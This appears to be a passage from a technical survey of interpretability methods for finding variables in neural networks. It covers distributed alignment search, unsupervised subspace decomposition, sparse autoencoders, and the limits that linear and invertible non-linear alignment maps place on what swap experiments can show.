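| Option's position, science questions (Llama-3.1-8B) | 84 | 82 | 83 | 67 | 72 |
| City's continent (Llama-3.1-8B) | 83 | 80 | 74 | 72 | 62 |
| City's country (Llama-3.1-8B) | 64 | 59 | 54 | 57 | 53 |
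| Carrying a 1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 65 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 45 |
| Carrying a 1 (Gemma-2-2B) | 35 | 43 | 44 | 44 | 35 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS performs best overall and that autoencoder features are no better than neurons. But the lead of DAS varies a lot. For the option's position, it was 17 points in the colour questions and 1 point in the science questions. The lead was usually larger when scores were averaged over layers, so part of the advantage of DAS is that it works at more layers.

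For the letter of the correct option, copying the whole vector was enough. At the best layer, copying scored 100% on the science questions in both models, while DAS scored 94% in Gemma-2-2B and 99% in Llama-3.1-8B. By that layer, the vector presumably contained little else that affected the answer. DAS has an advantage mainly when several variables share a vector and only one of them should change.

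No method found a convincing carry variable. The results for Gemma-2-2B were at chance level, and those for Llama-3.1-8B were only slightly better. Gemma-2-2B splits a two-digit number into two tokens, while Llama-3.1-8B keeps it as one. Both models may add numbers without a carry variable, or they may store one in a form that no rotation can separate.

### Counting without number words

A low score can be useful when another causal model scores high on the same network. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on a task in which no token stood for a number. Each sequence had 1 to 20 items followed by a signal, after which the network had to produce the same number of response tokens and stop.

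A program could solve this task with a variable for the current phase and one counter that goes up for each item and down for each response. It could also use two counters that both go up, and stop when they are equal. The two programs behave identically but predict different results after a swap. An intervention counted as successful only if the network got all the remaining responses and the stop right.

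They tested two types of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, which differ in how they update their activations:

| Variable | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Single counter | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Phase | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Item counter (two-counter program) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Response counter (two-counter program) | 0.42 | 0.54 |

These networks therefore seem to keep a single count that goes up and then down. Swaps failed more often for large counts and for large differences between the base and the source, so the count was not quite like a whole number in a computer program. Grant and colleagues also tried swapping individual neurons. In an LSTM with 20 neurons, two closely followed the count, but swapping both had the right effect only 40% of the time.

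When the task was changed so that items and responses used the same token, the score for the single counter fell to 0.37 in the GRUs but stayed at 0.96 in the LSTMs. The GRUs still solved the task, so they must have stored the necessary information in another way. A linear map that need not be orthogonal raised their score to 0.99, but it also fitted the two-counter program well.

Two-layer transformers used another method. Replacing a token's entire vector after the first layer with one from another sequence left the output unchanged in 96% of cases, so that vector couldn't have held a running count that the network relied on. DAS scored 0.11 for a counter in transformers without position information and 0.13 in those with it. The scores rose to 0.88 and 0.80, respectively, for a program that gives each item the value +1 and each response the value −1, and adds up all the values again at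 every step. The score of 0.80 may be lower because a transformer with position information can partly solve the task by tracking position. The score increased when the researchers inserted meaningless tokens to make position a poor guide to the count.

### Which pronoun comes next?

In larger language models, several mechanisms can affect the same answer. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi et al., 2026) studies short texts that introduce a technician as *they*, mention a customer as *she*, and then return to the technician. The right pronoun is *they*, but a model might repeat the latest pronoun, *she*, or choose *he* because of a stereotype about technicians. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right pronoun 83% of the time without the sentence about the customer and 51% with it.

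The researchers wrote one causal model for each mechanism: binding the pronoun to the person, recency, and stereotype. They trained Boundless DAS on each causal model in six language models. At the best layer, interchange accuracy ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 for binding, 0.64 to 1.00 for recency, and 0.60 to 0.90 for stereotype. Each language model therefore had a block for each mechanism that could often change the pronoun as predicted.

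This does not show that the three blocks are distinct, since the mechanisms often lead to the same pronoun. Trinley and colleagues therefore tested each rotation on data designed to isolate each mechanism. In Gemma-2-9B, the recency rotation scored 0.99 on the recency data and at most 0.12 on the other two sets. But on the binding data, the binding rotation scored 0.51, lower than the stereotype rotation's 0.70. The other models also showed a fairly distinct recency rotation and considerable overlap between binding and stereotype, so the results support two separate parts better than three. Binding and stereotype both link a pronoun to an occupation, which may explain the overlap.

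The paper also reports that a weighted combination of the three mechanisms accounts for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour. That figure measures the similarity between predicted and actual pronoun probabilities, not interchange accuracy. The combination was fitted to results from whole-state patching, without the rotations. A version with only the binding mechanism reached 70% to 98%, so a high similarity is weak evidence that all three are needed.

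### Training on effects or on activations

DAS and DISCOVER can find different variables in the same network because they minimise different errors. DISCOVER minimises the distance between its formula and the activation, so a variable matters only as much as the activation varies with it. Leaving out a variable that accounts for 1% of the variance raises the error by only that 1%, even if the output depends on it completely. DAS could still find that variable, because its loss depends only on the output. DISCOVER can also fit a variable that strongly affects the activation but that later layers don't use. Swapping it on its own would not change the output, so DAS should get a low score for it.

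DAS finds a block but gives no formula for the values inside it, so it has to take them from a source input, whereas DISCOVER can compute a vector. But DISCOVER needs a list of the items and roles in every input, while DAS needs only the values of the variables in the causal model. This makes DAS easier to apply to a variable such as "w = x", which the network has to compute.

In a DAS intervention, everything outside the block comes from the network's own run on the base. Interchange accuracy can therefore reach 100% even if the network needs a large remainder. Full replacement with DISCOVER discards the remainder, so it is a stricter test of whether the named variables are sufficient.

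DISCOVER gives more independent evidence than DAS about the effect of a single part, because it never trains on interventions. A successful DAS swap on new pairs of the same kind shows only that the rotation generalises to similar inputs. Tests on changes that training did not cover, such as Alpaca's new price range and answer words, give stronger evidence for DAS.

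## Can the parts be found without naming the variables first?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find only variables that the researcher has already written into a causal model, so it won't reveal a variable that the network uses but nobody thought of. Unsupervised methods first split the activations without labels, and the researcher then works out what each part holds.

### Why activations alone are not enough

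Many variables vary independently. The subject of a sentence, for example, tells us little about its tense. We can therefore search for coordinates that vary independently, but this doesn't always identify the variables, because different sets of coordinates can be equally independent. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the same bell curve around 0. Their scatter plot is round, so it looks the same after any rotation. The coordinates (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2 are therefore also independent and follow the same bell curve. Each of these mixes both variables, but even with unlimited data we couldn't tell which pair is the original.

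Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond bell curves. For any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, infinitely many transformations mix every factor into every new coordinate but leave the distribution unchanged. A method that receives only observations therefore needs further assumptions about both its model and the data to recover the factors. The researchers also trained over 12,000 models on images, using six methods designed to separate the underlying factors. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and there was no apparent way to pick out the good models without labels.

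The theorem allows nonlinear transformations. If a method considers only linear ones and the factors don't follow bell curves, independence can be enough to recover them. Linear independent component analysis, a classical technique, is based on this. The search can therefore succeed, depending on what a method assumes. DAS gets its extra information from the causal model, and DISCOVER gets it from a list of items and roles (or from the items alone, if a second network learns the roles). Unsupervised methods have to assume something about how networks arrange their activations.

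### Values that rule each other out

A variable can have only one value at a time, but values of different variables can occur together. For example, if the previous word is *the*, it can't also be *a*. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) bases a method called neighbour distance minimisation (NDM) on this difference.

Their argument starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. (A feature is something that can be present or absent, such as "the previous word is *the*".) If two overlapping features are active together, their vectors can partly cancel, and later layers may respond incorrectly to the sum. If the features never occur together, the overlap does little harm. A network short of dimensions should therefore pack the values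 of one variable, which never occur together, into a small subspace and put different variables in orthogonal subspaces.

Huang and Hahn tested this with a toy network that compresses 40 features, x, into 12 numbers, h = Wx, and reconstructs them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The features formed two groups of 20. In each example, each group had a 25% chance of having no active feature. Otherwise, exactly one of its features was active, with a random strength between 0 and 1. After training, the directions within a group overlapped, but the two groups lay in perpendicular subspaces of five dimensions each. The reconstructions missed only 6% of the variance. When each group had a 75% chance of being inactive, features from different groups rarely occurred together, and the subspaces were no longer quite perpendicular.

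### Bringing neighbours closer

The researchers could find the subspaces in the toy network by looking at W, but with a language model they have only the activations. NDM uses the distances between activations to find the right rotation.

Suppose two variables each take the values 0, 1 and 2, and the activation is (x₁, x₂), which gives nine possible points. The first coordinate depends on only one variable, so it has three possible values. Each point shares its value with two others, and its nearest neighbour along that coordinate is at distance 0. The same is true of the second coordinate. Rotating the axes can give the coordinates (3x₁ + x₂)/√10 and (3x₂ − x₁)/√10. Each of these mixes both variables and has a different value for each of the nine points, so the nearest neighbour is 0.32 away.

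NDM divides the rotated activation into blocks and searches for the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

L(R) = (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ minₘ≠ₙ ‖(Rhₙ)ₛ − (Rhₘ)ₛ‖

where (Rhₙ)ₛ is block s of activation n after the rotation, and N is the number of activations. The inner minimum is the distance from one activation to its nearest neighbour within a block. Because R is orthogonal, it can't reduce these distances by shrinking the whole space.

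There is also a heuristic justification, which doesn't need the values to exclude one another. The total correlation of the blocks measures how far they are from being independent:

C = H(z₁) + H(z₂) + … + H(z_S) − H(z₁, z₂, …, z_S)

Here zₛ is block s and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The last term is the entropy of the whole activation, which a rotation doesn't change. Closer neighbours indicate lower entropy, so bringing neighbours closer within the blocks should reduce C. The link is only approximate, partly because the standard estimate of entropy uses the logarithms of the distances, while NDM uses the distances themselves. This justification also doesn't solve the problem of the round scatter plot, where every rotation gives the same distances on average, so NDM would have no basis for choosing one.

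The size of each block is also unknown at the start, so NDM adjusts it during training:

1. Divide the coordinates into small blocks of equal size. For GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 numbers, Huang and Hahn started with 24 blocks of 32.
2. Train R to reduce the neighbour distances. In the best version for GPT-2, each search covered about 410,000 activations.
3. Every few thousand steps, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks, which is how much one reveals about the other. Divide it by the number of coordinates in the pair.
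4. Merge pairs that score above a threshold and continue training. Stop when no pair does.

Merging is necessary because a variable may need more than one of the initial blocks. If so, its blocks remain dependent whatever the rotation.

For the toy network, NDM started with six blocks of two coordinates and ended with two blocks of six. Each final block depended almost entirely on one group of features. In toy networks with 160 and 400 features, the result was close but imperfect, because training sometimes got stuck with two groups mixed in one block.

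### Tests on known variables in GPT-2

Earlier research had traced what information GPT-2 Small uses in two tasks. In the Mary and John task from *MIB*, the model has to end the sentence with the name that occurs only once. In the other task, it completes *The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17* with a later year. Huang and Hahn based five tests on this research. The targets were the previous token, the position of the repeated name at two different layers, the repeated name itself, and the last two digits of the starting year.

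Each test copied one block at a time from an input in which the target was different, and measured the effect on the output. If a partition is good, nearly all the effect should come from one block. Huang and Hahn measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if every block has the same effect and close to 1 if a single block has all of it. They also calculated it after dividing each effect by the block's size or variance, so that one very large block couldn't guarantee a good score. The averages over all tests and versions were:

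| Partition | Mean concentration |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Principal components (two orderings) | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Original neurons | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

In the year test, changing one block of 64 coordinates reduced the total probability of valid years by 30 percentage points, and the next largest effect was 5 points. The result for the repeated name was less clear. Before any adjustment for size or variance, NDM's concentration was 0.50, compared with 0.74 for the clusters.

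The 0.71 is probably somewhat optimistic, because Huang and Hahn chose NDM's settings based on scores from these five tests. The 24 combinations they tried scored between 0.52 and 0.71, so the worst did no better than the clusters. Even when a block has a high concentration, it could also contain variables other than the target.

To find out what else the blocks held, Huang and Hahn looked for inputs that gave nearly the same activation within a block. There were 11 blocks after GPT-2's fifth layer. One held the previous token, one the position in the text, and one the topic. Five held slightly different information about the most recent words, and two had no clear interpretation. The remaining block indicated whether an uncommon token had occurred before, but otherwise seemed to hold the token itself, so it may combine two variables that a better partition would separate.

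### Copying from the text or recalling a fact

The researchers also applied NDM to two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. The prompts contained a false statement, such as *Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature*, and later an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as *Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in*. A model could copy *Literature* from the text or recall *Physics* from its training. Without an intervention, Qwen gave the copied answer about 60% of the time.

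Two kinds of altered prompt helped separate these mechanisms. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name removes the chance to recall a fact about him. Replacing only the first mention makes copying harder, because the name in the question no longer matches the earlier one. In Qwen, transferring one block of 256 coordinates from the first kind of prompt made the model always choose the answer in the text, while transferring it from the second kind had no effect. Another block, of 64 coordinates, affected only the copying mechanism. Gemma had similarly specialised blocks. In the baseline partitions, blocks that affected one mechanism typically affected the other too.

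These results suggest that the two mechanisms depend on different subspaces. They don't show whether the first block contains the recalled fact or something the model needs for recall, such as the name. Huang and Hahn are cautious here because nobody has traced these mechanisms in Qwen or Gemma as others have in GPT-2.

The NDM paper does not test whether the method can separate a city's country from its continent, as the RAVEL benchmark requires. The country usually determines the continent, and NDM has no labels to tell them apart, so it might well merge the two.

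Huang and Hahn also think the current partitions are too coarse. A variable with few values, such as whether a text is positive or negative, may need only one or two dimensions, but NDM's blocks for GPT-2 have at least 32 dimensions and can only grow. The assumption that different variables have perpendicular subspaces may also be too strict for language models, although *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports roughly perpendicular subspaces in transformers trained on data with known hidden factors.

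### A variable and a feature

A sparse autoencoder makes a different assumption, that only a few features are active at a time and that each has its own direction. It approximates an activation as

ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

where d₁ to dₘ are the directions in its dictionary. An encoder calculates the amounts a₁ to aₘ, nearly all of which are zero for a given input. A feature is thus either off or on to some degree. It resembles one value of a variable, whereas the variable itself corresponds to a subspace in which different points stand for different values.

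NDM can represent the previous token with one block. A sparse autoencoder would need one feature for "the previous token is *John*", another for "the previous token is *Mary*", and so on, with no indication that these features belong together or that only one should be active. This makes interchange interventions awkward, because the researcher must first work out which features exclude one another. If the base has *John* and the source has *Mary*, copying only the *Mary* feature's activation leaves both features on. Huang and Hahn tried to recover such groups by clustering features with similar directions.

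Single directions also represent variables inefficiently when the variables' values form a curve. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that Mistral-7B arranges the months roughly in a ring. Suppose the activations lie on a circle and only one feature can be active. With 12 evenly spaced directions, some points are 15 degrees from the nearest one, which causes an error of 26% of the radius. Halving this error takes about twice as many directions. But if two features can be active and their amounts can be negative, two perpendicular directions can reproduce every point exactly.

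Dalili and Mahdavi therefore give each feature a group of directions and limit the number of active groups. Their method assumes that an activation is a sum of a few low-dimensional parts, which makes it closer to a subspace decomposition. In Mistral-7B, one group retained the whole ring of months in calendar order. In matched comparisons on GPT-2, the groups were better at identifying members of a category from a few numbers but reconstructed the activations less accurately. *From Directions to Regions* does not use global directions. It assumes that activations fall into regions, each with a bell-curve distribution, and describes each activation by the centre of its region and its displacement from that centre.

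### Different dictionaries for the same activations

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders don't reveal the basic units of a network, because their dictionaries are incomplete and contain features that can be split further. They trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

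Larger dictionaries can also merge variables. With three colours and three shapes, six features can describe any object, but each object needs two active features. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and each object then needs only one. Because training penalises active features, it can produce the nine combinations instead of separate colours and shapes. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany.

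Dictionaries can differ even when their size and training data are the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

Some of this variation may come from choosing different directions within the same subspace. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds. Most features reappeared in almost every run or in almost none. The unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, but together they spanned similar subspaces in different runs. This favours subspaces over single features as the unit of analysis. However, the shared subspace's effective dimension was about 60% of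 the full space's dimension, far larger than a block for one variable would be.

A fixed dictionary doesn't guarantee a unique description either. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (2, 1) can be written using two features as either 2 × (1, 0) + (0, 1) or (1, 0) + (1, 1). *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that such ambiguity nearly disappears under certain conditions. These include sufficiently distinct directions for features that occur together and enough variety in the combinations.

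### Familiar features in new combinations

Sparsity can still help recover features that a linear probe would miss. Suppose three features have the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−1, −1). At most two are active at once, and their amounts a₁, a₂ and a₃ are between 0 and 1. The training data include features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. On all of these data, a probe can correctly tell whether a₁ is above 0.5 by checking whether the activation's first coordinate is above 0.5.

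Now let a₁ = 0.9 and a₃ = 0.8. The activation is (0.1, −0.8), and the probe gives the wrong answer. But no other combination of at most two features, with amounts of zero or more, produces this activation. Given the three directions, a method can therefore recover both amounts by searching for a sparse solution.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments of this kind, with up to 10,000 features and some combinations withheld from training. A search algorithm reached about 97% accuracy on the withheld combinations at every size when it was given the true directions and solved for the amounts separately for each input. Sparse autoencoders failed on the withheld combinations, and their features gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations.

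Either the encoder or the dictionary could have caused the autoencoders' failure. The researchers kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoders with the search algorithm. This barely helped, because many of the directions in the dictionaries were substantially wrong. A classical method, which alternates between solving for the amounts and updating the directions, did better on problems with up to 500 features. It reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for the probe. On much larger problems, it also failed to learn the right directions.

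On real activations, the differences were smaller. In eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for the classical method, 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. These tasks didn't withhold any combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does for concepts in ordinary text. The evidence for their explanation of why the methods fail on new combinations therefore comes from synthetic data, where the sparsity assumption holds by design.

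## How flexible may the transformation be?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates an activation before dividing it, whereas the matrix W in DISCOVER can also stretch and shear it. In Grant and colleagues' counting experiments, a general linear map succeeded where a rotation had failed, but it also fitted a rival program well. A more flexible transformation can find parts that a stricter one misses, but its success is weaker evidence about how they are arranged in the network.

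### Four levels of freedom

Saha and colleagues arrange three kinds of linear transformation in a nested hierarchy. Invertible non-linear networks form a fourth level:

| Transformation | What it can do to h | What a clean split would show |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Sort the neurons into groups | Each part already has its own neurons |
| Rotation | Also mix neurons, keeping lengths and angles | The parts lie in perpendicular subspaces |
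| Invertible linear map | Also stretch and shear | The parts lie in independent subspaces, perhaps at small angles |
| Invertible non-linear network | Also bend | h contains enough information to work out each part |

Each level includes the ones above it, so the strictest level that works is the most informative.

If h = (x₁ + x₂, x₂), changing x₁ moves h along (1, 0), and changing x₂ moves it along (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart. A rotation preserves that angle, so it cannot align them with separate coordinate axes, which are perpendicular. The linear map z = (h₁ − h₂, h₂) does separate the variables. If h = (x₁, x₂ + x₁²), no linear map works, because every coordinate that contains x₂ also contains x₁². The non-linear map z = (h₁, h₂ − h₁²) separates them by subtracting the square.

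A linear map can even separate directions that almost coincide. If changing x₂ moves h along (1, 0.01), multiplying the second coordinate by 100 recovers x₂, but it also multiplies any noise in that coordinate by 100. The condition number measures this distortion as the largest factor by which a map stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. It equals 1 for every rotation, about 2.6 for the map (h₁ − h₂, h₂), and about 200 for the map that separates the nearly identical directions. Saha and colleagues penalise high condition numbers, but some of their maps for image models still had condition numbers around 10,000.

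### Removing one task and sparing another

In the recurrent networks that had learned 11 tasks, each with 256 neurons, Saha and colleagues tried to separate two unrelated tasks: pointing in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and deciding which of two stimuli is stronger. The transformation Q divides the activation into block A for one task, block B for the other, and a remainder. The researchers train Q together with two linear readouts, minimising

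L = error of task A's readout from z_A + error of task B's readout from z_B + penalty

where the penalty keeps Q at the chosen level of the hierarchy. They call this a task-sufficiency objective, because each block must contain enough information for its task. But nothing in the loss prevents block A from also containing what task B needs, so the split needs a separate test.

The test is ablation. At every time step, the researchers apply Q, set one block to zero, apply Q⁻¹ and let the network continue. They look for what neuroscientists call a double dissociation: damage to one part impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a different part does the reverse. Their double dissociation index (DDI) is

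DDI = max(0, smaller intended drop in accuracy − larger unintended drop)

Another of their experiments illustrates the calculation. Here the networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal told them which to report. These are the average accuracies, in percent, with blocks found by a linear map:

| Part removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion block | 50.8 | 83.6 |
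| Colour block | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Remainder | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the DDI is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50%, which limits the index to about 0.37 in this task. Reorderings and rotations scored close to zero at every block size. The remainder also affected both decisions about equally.

For the two unrelated tasks, the results depended on how the neurons process their inputs. Some networks used tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and others used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU:

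| Transformation | DDI with tanh | DDI with softplus |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons assigned by their activity | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Best reordering found by training | 0.08 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The measure in the first row assigns each neuron to a task by comparing how much its activation varies during the two tasks. By this measure, 74% of the softplus neurons specialised in one of the tasks, but only 30% of the tanh neurons did. The tanh networks therefore keep the two tasks partly separate in a way that a neuron-by-neuron analysis would miss.

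Small differences between the scores mean little. In the softplus networks, the linear map scored slightly lower than the rotation. Every rotation is also a linear map, so training doesn't always find the best map. The scores for linear maps are also the best over all block sizes and condition-number limits the researchers tried.

The same selection did not help when the tasks overlapped. Saha and colleagues paired the task of comparing two stimuli with a version that added a delay and, separately, with one in which the network had to ignore a second set of stimuli. The best linear map scored at most 0.05 on these pairs. In the motion and colour networks, they also tried random maps that stretched the activation by the same factors as the learned ones, and maps trained on shuffled targets. The random maps scored about 0.001 and the shuffled-target maps about 0.01, compared with 0.26 for the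 learned maps. The freedom to stretch and shear was therefore not enough to create a split.

### Content and style, grammar and meaning

Pretrained image and language models don't come with two tasks to separate, so for these Saha and colleagues used pairs of inputs that share one aspect and differ in another. For images, one pair shows the same scene in two artistic styles, and another shows two scenes in the same style. For sentences, one pair has the same meaning in different words, and another has the same grammar but different content. The contrastive loss for a block is the average of

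−log [exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(x, xⱼ)/τ)]

where x⁺ is the input that shares the block's aspect with x, the xⱼ are inputs used for comparison, s is the similarity within the block, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls as x and x⁺ become more similar relative to the comparison inputs.

The researchers then looked up each input's nearest neighbours within each block. For Swin-Base, an image transformer, they calculated how many times more often neighbours shared an aspect in its own block than in the other block. For GPT-2 XL, they calculated the intended block's lead in retrieval accuracy as a share of its own accuracy. A ratio of 1 or a lead of 0 means no separation:

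| Transformation | Style (ratio) | Content (ratio) | Grammar (lead) | Meaning (lead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Most of the other image models followed the same pattern. The exceptions were the ResNets, an older family of image networks, whose ratios stayed below 1.3 even with a linear map. When the researchers shuffled the content and style labels for Swin-Base, the separation disappeared. They also tried to separate the exact content of a digit picture from the identity of the digit. This failed, as it should, because the content determines the digit.

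The paper's abstract describes the content–style and grammar–meaning results as effects of ablation, but the experiments measured retrieval. The retrieval results show that the blocks sort inputs by different aspects, but not that the models use the blocks separately. The split in the image models has some outside support, since the style block better predicted activity in people's early visual areas and the content block better predicted activity in higher ones.

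These parts are also much broader than the variables in most decompositions. Style includes colours, textures and brushwork, and content includes objects, shapes and layout. In the recurrent networks, each part serves a whole task. A model could separate content from style and still mix an object's colour with its shape.

### An invertible network trained on image pairs

Linear maps can't straighten out a curved arrangement. An early non-linear method comes from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. They leave an existing image network unchanged and train a second network, T, to transform its activations. A basic step in T splits an activation into two halves, a and b, keeps a, and replaces b with

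b′ = b × s(a) + t(a)

where s and t are ordinary neural networks and s is never zero. Since a is still available, we can recompute s(a) and t(a) and recover b exactly. (Subtracting h₁² from h₂ in the earlier example is a step of this kind.) T shuffles the coordinates between steps so that all of them can change.

The output of T consists of one block, or factor, for each concept, plus a remainder. Pairs of images define the concepts. For "animal species", for example, each pair shows two animals of the same species. The loss for images p and q that share concept F includes the term

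‖z_F(q) − σ z_F(p)‖² / (1 − σ²)

where z_F is the factor for the concept and σ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how closely the two images should agree. For every other factor, the loss treats the two images as unrelated. It also rewards T for spreading the activations out, since T could otherwise make all factors agree by shrinking them to zero.

Esser and colleagues set the number of dimensions for each factor according to how strongly the activations of paired images correlate. They compared two networks for coloured digits, each with a 64-dimensional activation. In an autoencoder, which reproduces the image, the digit received 12 dimensions and the colour 19. In a classifier, which only names the digit, the digit received 22 and the colour 11.

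Because T is invertible, it loses no information, and activations with an edited factor can be mapped back into the original network. Esser and colleagues replaced the colour factor of one image with that of another, applied T⁻¹ and ran the rest of the autoencoder. The digit took on the new colour and kept its shape. This is effectively an interchange intervention, but the evidence is mainly a set of example images. In the classifier, random changes to the digit factor often changed the predicted digit, while changes to the colour factor had almost no effect, even though the activation still contained the colour.

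No invertible map can recover information that a network has discarded. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) therefore combines the activation with a separate autoencoder's code for the same image. An invertible network extracts from this code the information missing from the activation. Varying that information while keeping the activation fixed produces different images, and the differences between them show what the network has discarded.

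### Why an unrestricted map can align anything

With a flexible enough T, it becomes unclear whether a successful swap reflects the structure of the original network or the work of T. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an unrestricted invertible map can align any network with any algorithm, so that every interchange intervention succeeds. The theorem has five premises:

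1. **The inputs are countable.** This means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. It holds for text and for digital images.
2. **Different inputs have different activations in every layer.** Randomly initialised transformers satisfy this with probability 1 if their numbers have unlimited precision. For trained networks it is an assumption, but the researchers found no two identical activations among 1.28 million inputs to a network trained on the equality task.
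3. **In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.** A language model can in theory have words that it never ranks first, but this seems rare in practice.
4. **The network is large enough.** It needs a neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in an order that matches the computation, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. **The network solves the task.** It must give the same answer as the algorithm for every input.

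The fifth premise limits "any" to cases where the algorithm and the network agree on every input. But the theorem still guarantees a perfect alignment when the algorithm has intermediate variables that the network never computes.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Suppose the map writes an input's number into every coordinate, so the activation for input 17 becomes (17, 17) and the activation for input 42 becomes (42, 42). Each coordinate then identifies the input, and therefore the value of every variable. If input 17 is the base and input 42 is the source, replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (42, 17).

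No input has this code, so the inverse map can send it to any unused activation. The code identifies both the base and the source, which together determine the answer the algorithm would give after the swap. By the third premise, some activation makes the network give that answer. Small changes to an activation don't change the answer, so uncountably many activations give it, and each swap can have its own. The map can therefore make every swap succeed while remaining invertible. This requires only that the network has a distinct activation for each input and can produce each answer.

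### Aligning networks that can't do the task

The theorem shows only that such a map exists. To test whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments on the equality task with a RevNet, an invertible non-linear network, in place of the rotation. Rotations were much worse at swapping the equality variables in the trained network's third layer than in earlier layers. With a RevNet, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer.

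They ran a more direct test on networks whose algorithm they knew. If a, b and c are true-or-false statements, then "(a and b) or (b and c)" always has the same value as "b and (a or c)". They trained one network to store "a and b" and "b and c" in its second layer. Rotations scored perfectly for these two variables but only about 0.75 for b and "a or c", the variables of the equivalent formula. A RevNet scored close to 1 for both pairs. When they trained another network to use the equivalent formula, rotations again scored higher for the variables the network used, while the RevNet again scored about the same for both pairs.

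However, a RevNet of practical size can't align everything. For the identity of the first object in the equality task, its accuracy stayed around 50%. It could fit this variable with over 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples, but on 1.28 million it reached at most 55%, even on the training data.

Sutter and colleagues also tested untrained networks. In a randomly initialised network for the equality task, the most complex maps exceeded 80% interchange accuracy. They then tested Pythia language models on the Mary and John task, where the model has to name the recipient of a gift. They swapped the variable that records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Of the four model sizes, only the two larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet a RevNet reached nearly perfect interchange accuracy in randomly initialised models of all four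 sizes.

The random models don't meet the fifth premise, so the theorem doesn't explain these results. The RevNet is probably doing the task itself. The random layers before the swap preserve enough information about the words for the RevNet to compute who is giving. The layers after it output one name for some activations and the other name for others, so the RevNet only has to learn which activations to supply.

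### Can restrictions solve the problem?

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, rotations came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. Sutter and colleagues consider the restriction sensible when we have reason to expect that the network stores the variable linearly. But a low score under this restriction is ambiguous, because the network might lack the variable or store it non-linearly.

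Linear maps can also perform some of the computation attributed to the network. If the activations for a set of inputs are linearly independent, a linear readout can assign them any labels. This requires at least as many neurons as inputs, a condition that is easier to approach with a large network and a small dataset. Geiger and colleagues had already found that rotations can beat chance in very large random networks, and in Sutter and colleagues' experiments rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

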